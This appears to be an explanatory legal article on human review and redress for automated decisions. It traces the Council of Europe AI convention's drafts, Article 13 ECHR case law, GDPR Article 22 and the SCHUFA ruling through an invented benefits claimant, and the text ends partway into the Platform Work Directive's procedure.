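# Redress and human review of automated decisions that affect fundamental freedoms

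## What are redress and human review of an automated decision?

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes or substantially contributes to. Public authorities use such systems to distribute welfare benefits and handle immigration and asylum claims, and companies use them to judge creditworthiness and recruit staff. Human review is a fresh look at the decision by a person who has the power to change it. Redress means putting a wrong right by reversing the decision, correcting the data behind it, repaying money, paying compensation, or changing the system. A person can get either one without the other.

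### A housing benefit stopped by a score

Joan Pellow, an invented claimant, rents a flat and receives €600 a month in housing benefit from her city. Once a month, the city's benefits office runs a fraud-detection program over all its claims. The program uses her claim form, tax records and the population register, which still lists her grown-up son at her address. He moved out in March, but a registry clerk never processed the form. A person could already intervene at this stage, since the clerk could clear the backlog or the office could ask Pellow about the mismatch before relying on it, but nobody does. The program compares her claim for one adult with a register entry for two and puts her fraud risk at 84 out of 100.

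A score of 84 has an effect only because a manager set the threshold at 80 and decided that the office suspends payment above it. The manager could have chosen a threshold of 90, or a phone call instead of a suspension. The analysts who built the program could have checked how many of the people above 80 had really cheated. These are also human interventions, and they affect thousands of claimants at a time, but nobody who makes them opens Pellow's file.

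On a Tuesday morning, an official sees a list of forty flagged claims, each with a score and a "confirm" button. He could read the file, call Pellow and leave the payment running, but he confirms all forty before lunch. A colleague then signs a letter that mentions "irregularities in household composition" and a right to complain within thirty days. She could have named the son and given Pellow two weeks to answer before the payment stopped, but the office stops it from the first of the month.

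Pellow works out what the phrase must refer to and complains, enclosing her son's new lease. The official who handles complaints could restore the payment immediately, but he looks at the same register entry and rejects the complaint. Pellow appeals to a tribunal, where a judge hears her in the fifth month, reads the lease and annuls the suspension. The city now owes her €3,000. Someone still has to pay her and correct the register, because the program will run again next month on the same data.

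### One safeguard without another

Pellow is the affected person here, and the city is the deploying body, the authority or company that uses a system to decide about people. The official's click was a prior review, a human review before the decision takes effect. The complaint and the appeal were later reviews, which she requested after the decision had taken effect. If the program had suspended her payment without an official's involvement, the decision would have been solely automated, meaning that no human took a meaningful part before it took effect. A good deal of law depends on whether forty confirmations in a morning amount to a meaningful part. The 2024 convention on artificial intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg, has a looser test: whether the system "substantially informed" the decision. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory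 Report* (2024), the official commentary on the treaty, each state may define that phrase for itself.

Human oversight is broader than review. It includes monitoring a whole system and having the power to stop it, and the Council of Europe treats the review of single decisions, before or after the event, as one part of it. An auditor who finds that nine in ten of the city's suspensions were justified may have overseen the program competently without helping Pellow, whose suspension was among the unjustified tenth. An explanation gives the reasons for a decision or an output. A simple one could list the factors the system uses. Contesting a decision means challenging it, or the use of the system behind it, with reasons and evidence.

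A person can receive an explanation, a review or redress without receiving the others. If the letter had set out her son, the register, the 84 and the threshold, but the city had provided no way to complain, Pellow would have had a full explanation and no review. She did get a review, but the letter she received barely explained the decision, and if she had not guessed that "household composition" meant her son, she would have had no evidence to send. The complaints official reviewed her case but did not correct the error. If the tribunal had annulled the suspension but the city had resumed payment only from the following month, she would have won her review and still lost €3,000. If the registry had found its own backlog and the city had repaid everyone affected, she would have received her money without anyone reconsidering her case.

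### Citron's statement of the problem in 2008

Lawyers noticed most of these gaps long before the current wave of AI. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Danielle Citron, then a law professor at the University of Maryland, described how American agencies had moved from using computers to help officials apply rules to using them as the primary decision makers. She sorted the systems by how much human involvement they allowed. Some allowed none. Others made a decision that people could appeal afterwards. For example, some programs paid a medical provider for only ten of twelve services because ten was the usual limit, without checking whether exceptional circumstances justified the other two. Benefits systems in Florida and Texas recommended a result, which a caseworker reviewed before issuing it. Citron found the same failures in all three types of system.

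Her most detailed example was the Colorado Benefits Management System, which went live in September 2004. By April 2007 programmers had put more than nine hundred incorrect rules into it. One of them caused the system to deny Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast and cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law authorised. The error rate in food stamp decisions rose from about 2.9 per cent before the launch to 7.4 per cent in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5 per cent.

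The error in Pellow's case was a wrong fact, which a lease can disprove. A wrong rule is much harder to contest from a single case, because every document in the file may be correct. In Colorado, claimants could not readily tell which kind of error had affected them, and the system kept no audit trail recording the facts and rules behind each step.

Citron doubted that a hearing would catch such errors, partly because people who get a poor notice either do not ask for a hearing or arrive with little to argue, and partly because hearing officers tend to presume that the computer is right (psychologists call this automation bias). An expert could examine the program for errors, but American courts decide how much procedure a person is owed by weighing its cost against its benefit, a test the Supreme Court laid down in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Under that test, an expert costs too much for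 one claimant, even if a corrected rule would spare thousands of others. Citron wanted courts to count the benefit to those others. She also wanted agencies to train hearing officers in the fallibility of automated systems and to make them explain in detail how far they had relied on one.

Some refusals never reached a hearing. In 2005, Florida's online benefits form was the only way to apply, and it had no menu option for a relative applying on a child's behalf. These relatives could not apply, so caseworkers had no decision to overrule.

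Citron drew her examples from systems that had visibly failed, so they cannot be used to estimate how common such failures were. They do show how failures affect claimants, a subject later writers kept returning to. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) extended the argument to scores and called for meaningful opportunities to challenge decisions based on them. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) describes the same problems in public benefits: unexplained cuts, no audit trails, and limited help from the courts for the people affected.

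### The right to an effective remedy

Citron based her argument on the due process guarantees of American law. A European in Pellow's position would look to the right to an effective remedy under Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 2(3) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty. Both treaties apply to these systems, though they are decades older. The drafters of the AI convention adopted their terms and, as the Council of Europe stresses, did not intend to create any new human rights. They used "human rights" to include "fundamental freedoms" in countries whose law distinguishes the two.

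The Council of Europe is an international organisation founded in 1949, with 46 member countries. Its European Convention on Human Rights is interpreted by the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which has the final say on what the convention means and whose judgments bind the states concerned. The European Union is a separate body with 27 members, its own parliament and its own Court of Justice, in Luxembourg. The European Council, despite its similar name, is part of the Union. All 27 Union states also belong to the Council of Europe, according to its *Member States* page, so in France Pellow could invoke both bodies of law. In Switzerland, which is outside the Union, she would rely on the Strasbourg convention and national law. The Union can also join the Council of Europe's treaties in its own right, and it ratified the AI convention on 15 May 2026, the Council of Europe (2026)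 reported.

Under the commentary on the AI convention, a remedy is effective if it can directly put right the situation complained of, and accessible if it has enough procedural safeguards to be meaningful for the person concerned. The case law, collected in the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), is more demanding in its details. The body that hears the complaint need not be a court, and an ombudsman may be enough, but the judges check its independence and it must normally have the power to give a binding decision. In *Chahal v. the United Kingdom* (1996), an advisory panel on deportation fell short because it could only give the minister advice, which was neither binding nor disclosed, and the man concerned had no right to a lawyer before it.

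The body must also examine the merits. In *Hasan and Chaush v. Bulgaria* (2000), the national supreme court had examined only whether the competent authority had issued a decree on the leadership of the Muslim community, and the European Court of Human Rights held that this was not an effective remedy. A tribunal that checked only whether an authorised official had pressed "confirm" would make the same mistake. But several remedies together may satisfy Article 13 even if none does alone, so the weak complaint stage in Pellow's case need not breach it if the tribunal reviews the decision properly.

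Article 13 does not generally require review before a decision takes effect. The European Court of Human Rights accepted remedies after the event in *M.S. v. Sweden* (1997), where one public authority had passed a patient's medical data to another. It rejected them in *Bączkowski and Others v. Poland* (2007), where organisers could get a ruling on the refusal of their public events only after the planned dates had passed. The difference seems to be whether a late ruling can still repair the harm. Delay can defeat a remedy in the same way. In *Kadiķis v. Latvia (no. 2)* (2006), a man spent fifteen days in detention, and the authority responsible had fifteen or thirty days to answer a complaint. If Pellow loses her flat in the fourth month, the city can still pay her €3,000 of arrears in the fifth, but it cannot so easily give her back the flat. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors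 the Covenant, interprets it in *General Comment No. 31* (2004) as sometimes requiring states to provide interim measures for such harm while a claim is pending.

The UN Human Rights Committee is also firmer about what a state must do once a violation is established. The state must stop the violation if it is still going on, make reparation to the victim and prevent the same thing from happening again. Reparation may mean restitution, compensation, an apology or a change in laws and practices. For Pellow, it would be the restored payment, the €3,000 and the corrected register. The Strasbourg judges likewise insist that authorities carry out a remedy once someone has won it. Under both bodies' standards, a remedy can be effective even if the claimant loses, for example because she really had hidden a second adult in the flat.

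The Covenant does not bind banks or employers directly, but states must protect people against acts by private parties that impair their rights. The UN Human Rights Committee names work and housing as areas where people need protection from discrimination.

Article 13 lets people enforce their Convention rights at home before they turn to Strasbourg, so it does not require a remedy for a mistake that affects no such right. Pellow would therefore have to tie her complaint to another Convention right, such as respect for her home or the protection of property, and the complaint would have to be "arguable". She would not have to prove the violation first because, as the European Court of Human Rights reasoned in *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), nobody can establish a violation before an authority without first being able to complain to it. But the Court held in *Boyle and Rice v. the United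 Kingdom* (1988) that Article 13 does not require a remedy for every supposed grievance, however weak. In *Kiril Zlatkov Nikolov v. France* (2016), it found a complaint not arguable because the applicant had suffered no significant disadvantage. Pellow's five months without help with the rent could plausibly support an arguable complaint. If the program had only misspelt her name or delayed one payment by two days, she would probably have to seek a remedy under ordinary national law.

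## What did the Council of Europe's drafts promise, and what does the treaty require?

Neither Article 13 nor the Covenant mentions a human reviewer, presumably because nobody in 1950 or 1966 expected review to be automated. In June 2022, the chair of the Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence proposed a treaty that would have given Pellow "a right to human review" of her suspension. The member states negotiated for almost two years with the European Union and eleven non-member countries, while 68 representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers. The treaty that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 contains no right to human review.

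### How the right disappeared

Article 7(2) of the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2022) covered any decision that an AI system took or substantially informed and that affected a person's human rights, fundamental freedoms, or "legal rights and interests". It would have required the state to ensure that the person learned about the system and had a right to human review. Pellow could have relied on her entitlement to housing benefit under national law, without arguing that losing it interferes with her home or her property.

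But domestic law would have determined the grounds for exercising this right, and states could have restricted it for purposes as broad as the country's economic well-being. The draft also didn't specify who should do the review, how quickly, or whether the reviewer could change the decision. The review by the complaints official who looked at the same register entry and rejected Pellow's complaint might have satisfied the draft.

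The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023), dated 6 January, gave redress its own Article 19 and moved human review to Article 20(1). The right to human review now covered only decisions affecting human rights and fundamental freedoms, so Pellow would have needed the argument about her home. However, states could now restrict the right only where this was necessary and proportionate in pursuit of a legitimate public interest.

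The committee then went through the January text for the first time. The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023), which followed in July, omits the right to human review. Its Article 14 instead provides for "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" under the law that already applies. The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023), from December, mentions human review again, but only in a phrase introducing the states' duty to ensure the procedural guarantees, "Recognising the importance of human review / [oversight]". A court could have used the phrase to interpret those guarantees, but could hardly have relied on it to order a review. The negotiators removed the phrase before the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which represents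 the member governments, adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024.

| Text | Review of decisions | Remedies | Dealing with a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Article 7(2): notice of the system's use and "a right to human review" | Article 5(5): "appropriate redress mechanisms" | Article 7(4): a right to know and, where appropriate, the option of a human |
| January 2023 | Article 20(1): "a right to human review of the decisions" | Article 19: redress for "any unlawful harm or damage" to human rights, and enough information to contest | Article 20(2): a right to know and, where appropriate, the option of a human |
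| July 2023 | Article 14(1): "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" | Article 13: "effective remedies" for violations, and enough information to contest | Article 14(2): as in January, except that no notice is due where the machine is obvious |
| December 2023 | Article 15(1): procedural guarantees, "Recognising the importance of human review / [oversight]" | Article 14: "accessible and effective remedies"; a right to complain, still in brackets | Article 15(2): notice only |
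| Final text, 2024 | Article 15(1): procedural guarantees | Article 14: accessible and effective remedies "to the extent remedies are required"; information; complaint to authorities | Article 15(2): states "shall seek to ensure" notice |

The drafts also dropped a right to deal with a human instead of a machine. Until July 2023 they gave people this option where appropriate, but by December they required only that people be told they were dealing with a machine. Other changes favoured the affected person. The final treaty requires remedies to be accessible as well as effective, and it requires a way to complain, which the July draft lacked.

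The states negotiated confidentially, and none of the drafts names anyone who wanted the right removed. According to the notes on the drafts, the chair proposed the June 2022 text and prepared the January text with the secretariat's help. An asterisk in the July text marks Article 14 as another of the chair's proposals, which the committee had not yet discussed. So the negotiating states never recorded their agreement to the right to human review, and the chair also proposed the wording that replaced it. Objections during the first reading may have prompted the change, but the drafts give no reason for it.

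### Article 14: remedies, information and complaints

Article 14 requires a state to make accessible and effective remedies available for human rights violations that result from AI systems, but only "to the extent remedies are required by its international obligations" and consistently with its own legal system. If a country owes Pellow a remedy under Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights, it owes her the same remedy when a program contributed to the violation, but this provision adds no remedy where other treaties require none. Canada, Japan and the United States have signed the AI treaty but cannot join the European Convention, so their duties would come from the Covenant and any other treaties they have ratified. Norway could therefore have to provide more than the United States under the same provision.

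Governments may also rely on existing measures, since Article 14 requires them to "adopt or maintain" measures. The Explanatory Report (Council of Europe, 2024) explains that existing legislation, circulars and even non-binding guidance may count. A state with a decent complaints office and a tribunal could probably ratify without passing any new law on remedies.

The second paragraph of Article 14 is more specific. Subparagraph (a) requires states to ensure that relevant information is documented about any system that could significantly affect human rights, and about how the deploying body uses it. That information must go to the bodies authorised to see it and, "where appropriate and applicable", to the affected person. Under subparagraph (b), it must be sufficient for that person to contest a decision that the system made or substantially informed and, where relevant and appropriate,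 the use of the system itself.

To contest the decision, Pellow needs to know that the register still lists her son, but to contest the use of the program, she would need to know how often people who score above 80 turn out to be honest, and perhaps why the manager chose 80. The letter about "irregularities in household composition" included none of this information. Of the treaty's provisions, subparagraph (b) would have helped her most.

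A city that doesn't want to disclose anything about a fraud program could argue that telling claimants about it is not "appropriate" under subparagraph (a), which would leave subparagraph (b) with nothing to apply to. This seems a poor reading, because information that never reaches a person cannot be sufficient for her to contest anything. The city could also rely on the exceptions that the Council of Europe accepts for public order, security and other important public interests. Those might justify keeping the threshold secret, since a cheat who knew it could stay just below it, but they would hardly justify withholding the information about the son.

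Subparagraph (c) requires "an effective possibility" of complaining to competent authorities, which may include the national body that oversees the treaty. In some situations, a public interest organisation may also complain if national law allows it, but the treaty does not oblige any state to allow it. Complaints by organisations could matter a good deal for wrong rules of the kind Citron found in Colorado, which a single claimant can seldom detect.

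### Article 15: the safeguards that replaced human review

Article 15(1) uses stronger verbs: each state "shall ensure" that effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights are available to people affected by an AI system that "significantly impacts upon the enjoyment of human rights". The article does not list these protections. They must be "in accordance with the applicable international and domestic law", so a person has to look for their content elsewhere, such as in the case law on Article 13 or a national statute on administrative appeals.

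Paragraph 103 of the Explanatory Report comes closest to listing the guarantees. Where a system takes or substantially informs decisions affecting human rights, they "should, for instance, include human oversight", including review by humans before or after the decision. Where appropriate, the people assigned to oversight should have the competence, training and authority to do it. Human review therefore remains as an example in the commentary. Because the review may come after the decision, a state can follow the example and still let the city stop Pellow's rent money and look at her lease five months later.

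The Explanatory Report has limited weight. It states at the outset that it is not "an instrument providing an authoritative interpretation" of the treaty, although it may help readers understand the text. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a judge would have to start with the ordinary meaning of the treaty's terms, in their context and in the light of its purpose. The judge could then consult the report and perhaps the drafts, but could not find a state in breach merely for ignoring paragraph 103 of the report.

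Under Article 15(2), states must "seek to ensure", as appropriate for the context, that people who interact with an AI system are notified that they are not dealing with a human. The Council of Europe gives chatbots on government websites as an example, and exempts cases where it is obvious that the system is a machine or where notice would defeat the system's purpose, as in some police work. This rule does not help Pellow, because the program processed her file without her ever interacting with it. The June 2022 draft would have entitled her to know that the city had used the program, but under the final text she depends on the qualified duty in Article 14(2)(a).

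### Two thresholds that each state sets

Articles 14 and 15 apply in full only to AI systems whose effects are significant enough. In paragraph 101 of the commentary, the Council of Europe explains that "significantly affect" and "significantly impacts" set a threshold, and that each state examines whether a given system crosses it, considering the context and its existing human rights law. A program that decides the order in which clerks open the post would presumably fall below the threshold. One that stops people's rent money should be above it, but a government could argue that a suspension of a few weeks is not significant if the arrears are paid afterwards.

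The other threshold, "substantially informed", limits the duty to provide enough information to contest a decision. States may define the term themselves, consistently with human rights law. If Pellow's country decides that a system substantially informs a decision only when the official has no other material in front of him, the city could say that the score did not substantially inform the official's decision, because he had the files for all forty claims he confirmed within reach, even though he opened none of them. If the country's test is instead whether the official would have suspended the payment without the score, Pellow is covered, because the official plainly would not have done so.

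Such a narrow definition could be challenged because it would defeat the purpose of the clause. But until the states that join the treaty compare their definitions, two countries could treat identical programs differently.

### Which systems and which organisations the treaty covers

The treaty covers a program only if it is an "artificial intelligence system", defined as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The Council of Europe contrasts such systems with simpler software that automatically executes rules written entirely by people. The Colorado system that Citron described would probably fall outside the treaty because programmers wrote its rules. Pellow's program is covered if analysts trained it on past fraud cases. It may not be covered if an official assigned forty points to a mismatch in the register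 and twenty to a late form, although the letter and the five months without money would be the same. The January 2023 draft was broader, covering systems that used statistical "or other mathematical techniques" to assist or replace human judgment. Article 13 of the European Convention applies regardless of how the software works.

The treaty fully covers public authorities, including cities, and private companies that act on their behalf, such as a contractor running a city's program. The obligation is looser for other private bodies, such as a bank deciding on a loan or a company choosing whom to interview. States must "address risks and impacts", but each can choose whether to apply the treaty's principles and obligations, including Articles 14 and 15, or take "other appropriate measures". According to the Council of Europe, those measures may be administrative or even voluntary. The first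 two drafts had applied to public and private actors alike, and in December 2023 the negotiators were still considering three competing versions of the clause.

Each state has to declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists three declarations. Norway will apply the treaty's obligations to private actors, while Ukraine will take other appropriate measures. The European Union will apply the obligations through its 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act and says that other Union law may contribute. For a rejected borrower in France, the obligations will therefore apply through Union law, which has its own rules on automated decisions. A rejected borrower in the United Kingdom, which signed without a declaration, cannot yet tell whether Article 14 will apply to the bank.

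A state also need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, provided that it respects international law and its own democratic institutions. The treaty does not cover matters of national defence. The Council of Europe interprets the security exception fairly narrowly. The treaty still covers ordinary policing unless national security is at stake, and it covers the civilian uses of a system that also has security uses. A visa applicant whom a program flags as a security risk may still find it hard to use Article 14, because the government knows why the program flagged her and she does not. The June 2022 draft let a state restrict the right to review by law on national security grounds if the restriction was necessary and proportionate, whereas the final text lets a state exclude the whole activity from the treaty.

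### Who checks that states comply

Individuals cannot bring complaints under this treaty. It has no court, and states settle disagreements about its meaning by negotiation or other peaceful means. Pellow cannot take a breach of the AI treaty's Article 14 to Strasbourg. Article 21 leaves existing rights untouched, so she can still bring a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights there once she has exhausted the remedies at home. In countries whose courts apply treaties directly, she could try to cite Article 14 before a national judge, but it mostly obliges states to adopt measures, and a judge may well find that too open-ended to decide a case.

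Governments that join the treaty mainly supervise one another. Each state must report to a Conference of the Parties, made up of the states that have joined, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can recommend how to interpret the treaty's terms, such as "substantially informed". According to the Council of Europe, these recommendations are not binding, but states should take them into account in good faith. The conference has no fixed timetable for its meetings.

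Article 26 requires each state to have at least one domestic body that oversees compliance independently and impartially, with the necessary powers, expertise and resources. The state may give this task to an existing data protection authority or equality body. The Council of Europe also accepts an oversight function inside a government department that assesses or supervises AI systems, as long as it is sufficiently separate from the people it supervises. A unit in the social affairs ministry might therefore qualify, though Pellow might reasonably wonder how closely it would examine a fraud program that saves the ministry money. The article does not require the oversight body to decide individual cases.

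### Did people lose a right?

An older Council of Europe treaty, Convention 108 of 1981, protects personal data, and a 2018 protocol modernised it. Article 9(1)(a) of the modernised text gives everyone a right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them and is based solely on automated processing, without having their views taken into consideration. A law can authorise such decisions if it lays down suitable safeguards. The modernised text covers both public bodies and companies, but it binds only states that ratify the protocol, which needed 38 ratifications to take effect.

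The modernised Convention 108 gives people a right to have their views considered when a decision is solely automated. That right may not cover Pellow, because the decision was not solely automated if the official's click counts as a meaningful part in it. The AI treaty does cover her, since it extends to decisions that a system only "substantially informed", but it gives her information and a complaint procedure instead of a right to have her views considered. The draft of January 2023 would have combined this broader reach with an explicit right to review, which no Council of Europe treaty does.

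Supporters of the final text can reply that Europeans already had the substance of the right. The Council of Europe stresses that the treaty makes existing guarantees effective for AI systems and does not weaken them. Article 13 of the European Convention already requires an authority that examines the merits of an arguable complaint and can normally give a binding decision, which is more than the undefined "human review" of the drafts. If a state replaced its benefits tribunal with a program, it would probably breach both that article and Article 15 of the AI treaty. Supporters can also point out that Pellow's problem was the lack of a letter explaining the decision, not a lack of human involvement.

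This reply is convincing for public decisions in Europe that affect a recognised human right. It is much weaker for a job applicant who is rejected by an employer's program in a country where no law entitles her to a review. Article 15 requires her government to keep existing guarantees effective, but she has no guarantees to begin with. The January 2023 draft explicitly covered employment and finance, and would have given her a review if the rejection affected one of her human rights, for instance by discriminating against her. For people like her, the looser rule on private companies probably matters as much as the missing phrase.

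An explicit right is also easier to use. Anyone can write "I request a human review under Article 20" on a complaint form, whereas an argument from Article 13 usually requires a lawyer and several judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. A government that wants to refuse a review can also now argue that the negotiators saw the right in a draft and left it out. This argument is weaker than it seems, because they replaced the right with a broader phrase and kept human review as an example in the commentary, but Pellow would still have to answer it.

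### The treaty is not yet in force

The treaty does not yet bind anyone. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, and in late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed only one, the European Union's of 15 May. Some websites wrongly give 2025 as the year the treaty entered into force. The European Parliament had consented in March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

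Ratification by the European Union counts towards the five ratifications the treaty needs, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the Union is not a member. None of its 27 states has signed separately, so those three will have to come from the fifteen members outside the Union that have signed, among them Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The treaty takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which starts when the last required ratification arrives. If that ratification arrived in December 2026, the treaty would apply from 1 April 2027.

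Switzerland is unlikely to be that quick. Its government wants to bring the treaty into Swiss law, mainly for state bodies and by changing the law sector by sector where possible (Burkhalter, *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI*, 2026), but the draft for public consultation was due only by the end of 2026. In October the government was still planning a survey of where its own authorities use AI and where the risks are (Inside IT, *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln*, 2026).

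## When does European Union law give a right to a human decision?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018 and binds banks and employers as well as cities. Its Article 22 gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. If the program had stopped Joan Pellow's housing benefit without an official's involvement, Article 22 would have applied to her. Whether it applies when an official has pressed "confirm" depends on how "solely" is interpreted.

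### The ban, the exceptions and the safeguards

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the right applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Stopping a benefit is an even clearer case, because it interrupts a legal entitlement. A program that chose which leaflet the city sends Pellow would presumably not have a significant enough effect.

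Although Article 22 is worded as a right, the CJEU treats it as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. So the city can't automate its suspensions, even if nobody objects.

There are three exceptions. A company may automate a decision if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. Union or national law may authorise automated decisions if it also sets suitable safeguards. Automated decisions are also allowed with the person's explicit consent. Pellow has no contract with the city, and consent from someone who needs the money for her rent would hardly be free, so the city would need a law. The preamble mentions that such a law may serve to monitor fraud and tax evasion. Even under an exception, an automated decision may use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public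 interest.

A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 does not list these safeguards for decisions authorised by law, which might have left Pellow with only the safeguards her parliament considered suitable. But the CJEU held that such a law must provide the same three.

Article 22 therefore requires a human to take a meaningful part in the decision before it takes effect, unless an exception applies. If one does, the decision may be fully automated, and the person gets human intervention only afterwards and on request. The GDPR allows a month to respond to the request, or three months if it is complex, and Article 22 does not require the city to keep paying in the meantime. Article 22 also does not define "human intervention", so the cursory look that Pellow's complaint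 received might count.

Enforcement can be slow. Uber's software blocked drivers' accounts, sometimes permanently, when it suspected fraud or when customer ratings were too low. A French human rights association complained in 2020 on behalf of 171 drivers. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, which handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, fined the company €824,990,000. According to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board, Uber has stopped the violations and appealed against the fine. The fine does not compensate the drivers for income they lost while their accounts were blocked.

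### An official who approves every score

The Uber case was easy in one respect because, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the CNIL, the French data protection authority, no human took any part in the deactivations. On a literal reading, "solely" excludes Pellow, because the program in her case only produced a score, and an official who could have left the payment running chose to suspend it.

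This literal reading would make Article 22 very easy to avoid. A city could automate its whole benefits office, hire one person to press "confirm", and owe claimants nothing under the article. Claimants would be worse off than under a fully automated system authorised by law, which would have to offer them human intervention on request. The European data protection authorities rejected this reading in their 2018 guidelines. Under those guidelines, a person who routinely applies the machine's output without any actual influence on the result does not count as human involvement. The guidelines do not bind judges, but the CJEU has also interpreted Article 22 to prevent circumvention.

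Pellow has a strong case on this view. The official opened none of the files, and the outcomes would have been the same if a script had confirmed them. Her case would be harder if he had spent five minutes on each file and still confirmed all forty. An approval rate of 100 per cent does not by itself prove that he failed to review the decisions, because a careful official would also approve nearly everything if the program were nearly always right. A court would have to find out what he looked at and whether he was free to refuse. The GDPR helps Pellow here because it requires the city to be able to demonstrate that it followed the rules, and she has no way of knowing how the official handled the files.

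### When a credit score is itself a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A woman whom the court papers call OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA had passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some entries that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined the method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

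OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018, and the commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether the score was itself an automated decision. On 7 December 2023, more than five years after her complaint, the CJEU ruled that it was if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

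On the first of the three conditions, the judges found the concept of a "decision" broad enough to cover the result of a calculation. The GDPR does not define the word, but under its preamble a decision may include a "measure". SCHUFA produced its scores automatically, which satisfied the second condition. On the third, the effect of the decision, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low.

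The judges also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to give OQ the information that the GDPR requires about the logic of an automated decision, because it would not have taken one. The bank might have to give her that information but would generally not have it. Dividing a decision between two companies could thus leave her without an explanation, and the ban would not cover the score.

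Under the ruling, a credit score that counts as a decision is still lawful if an exception covers it. Germany's statute on scoring might provide an exception by authorising such decisions. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted this because the statute regulates how businesses use scores, not how agencies produce them.

A borrower in OQ's position may still not get her loan. If an exception covers the score, she can ask SCHUFA for human intervention, and someone there can correct the score, but only the bank can lend her the money. If a bank employee took a meaningful part in the refusal, Article 22 does not require the bank to reconsider it.

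### Chains of systems and people

The CJEU gave no percentage for how strongly a lender has to draw on a score. It also described the score as playing a "determining role", which sounds stricter. The judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of what lenders do, as a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law site, noted. A court that hears different evidence, for instance from a bank that interviews applicants and approves a third of those with low scores, could reach a different result under the same law.

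The SCHUFA ruling would fit Pellow's case well if a company sold the fraud scores to her city, because the official suspended payment in all forty cases. But the city runs the program itself, so a single body produces the score, acts on it and holds all the information. The gap that worried the judges arose because three parties were involved. A court could still treat the score of 84 as a decision, since the word's broad meaning doesn't depend on who calculates the score. It could also look only at the suspension and ask whether the official's click was meaningful.

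Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, and Michael Veale, a law scholar at University College London, described such difficulties two years before the ruling, in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021). The paper examines multi-stage profiling, where a decision about a person involves several steps, some automated and some manual. Binns and Veale found five complications and doubted that courts or regulators could resolve them through clear, fair and consistent interpretations.

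Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications. A program rejects 800 and ranks the other 200, and a recruiter chooses twenty people to interview. The employer can truthfully say that its hiring involves human judgment, but no person considered the 800 rejected applications. Binns and Veale drew attention to this kind of selective automation, where a process has adequate human input in general but none for a particular group.

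It is also unclear whether the decision is the program's rejection, the ranking or the recruiter's choice. Nor is it clear how significant the screening was, because it ended the chances of 800 people but changed little for the applicant at the top of the list. A court could judge its significance by its possible effect on anyone, or only by its actual effect on the person complaining.

The recruiter cannot help the 800 applicants whose applications never reach her, however carefully she reads the rest. An early automated step can therefore rule out results that a later human would have chosen. This leads to Binns and Veale's last complication, which is that a court that examines the final step closely may overlook the earlier steps, where most of the applicants were rejected.

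Under SCHUFA, an early step can count as the decision if the later one draws "strongly" on it. The 800 probably did not need the ruling, because the preamble already names recruitment without human intervention. The case of an applicant whom the program ranked 190th is less clear. The recruiter was free to interview her but may have run out of time at number 150, and it is doubtful whether this amounts to drawing strongly on the ranking.

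### Platform workers get a review with deadlines

The Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, avoids much of this difficulty for people who work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. About 43 million people in the Union do such work, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. The review it provides covers decisions that an automated system takes or supports, so a platform cannot avoid review by having an employee confirm the system's decisions. The directive also allows only a human to make the initial decision in the most serious cases, where a worker is suspended or dismissed.

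Suppose an app flags a courier for fraud and a member of staff blocks her account on 1 March. Under Article 11 of the directive, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The platform must give her written reasons by 1 March, the day on which the block takes effect. It must also name a contact person with whom she can discuss the facts and the reasons.
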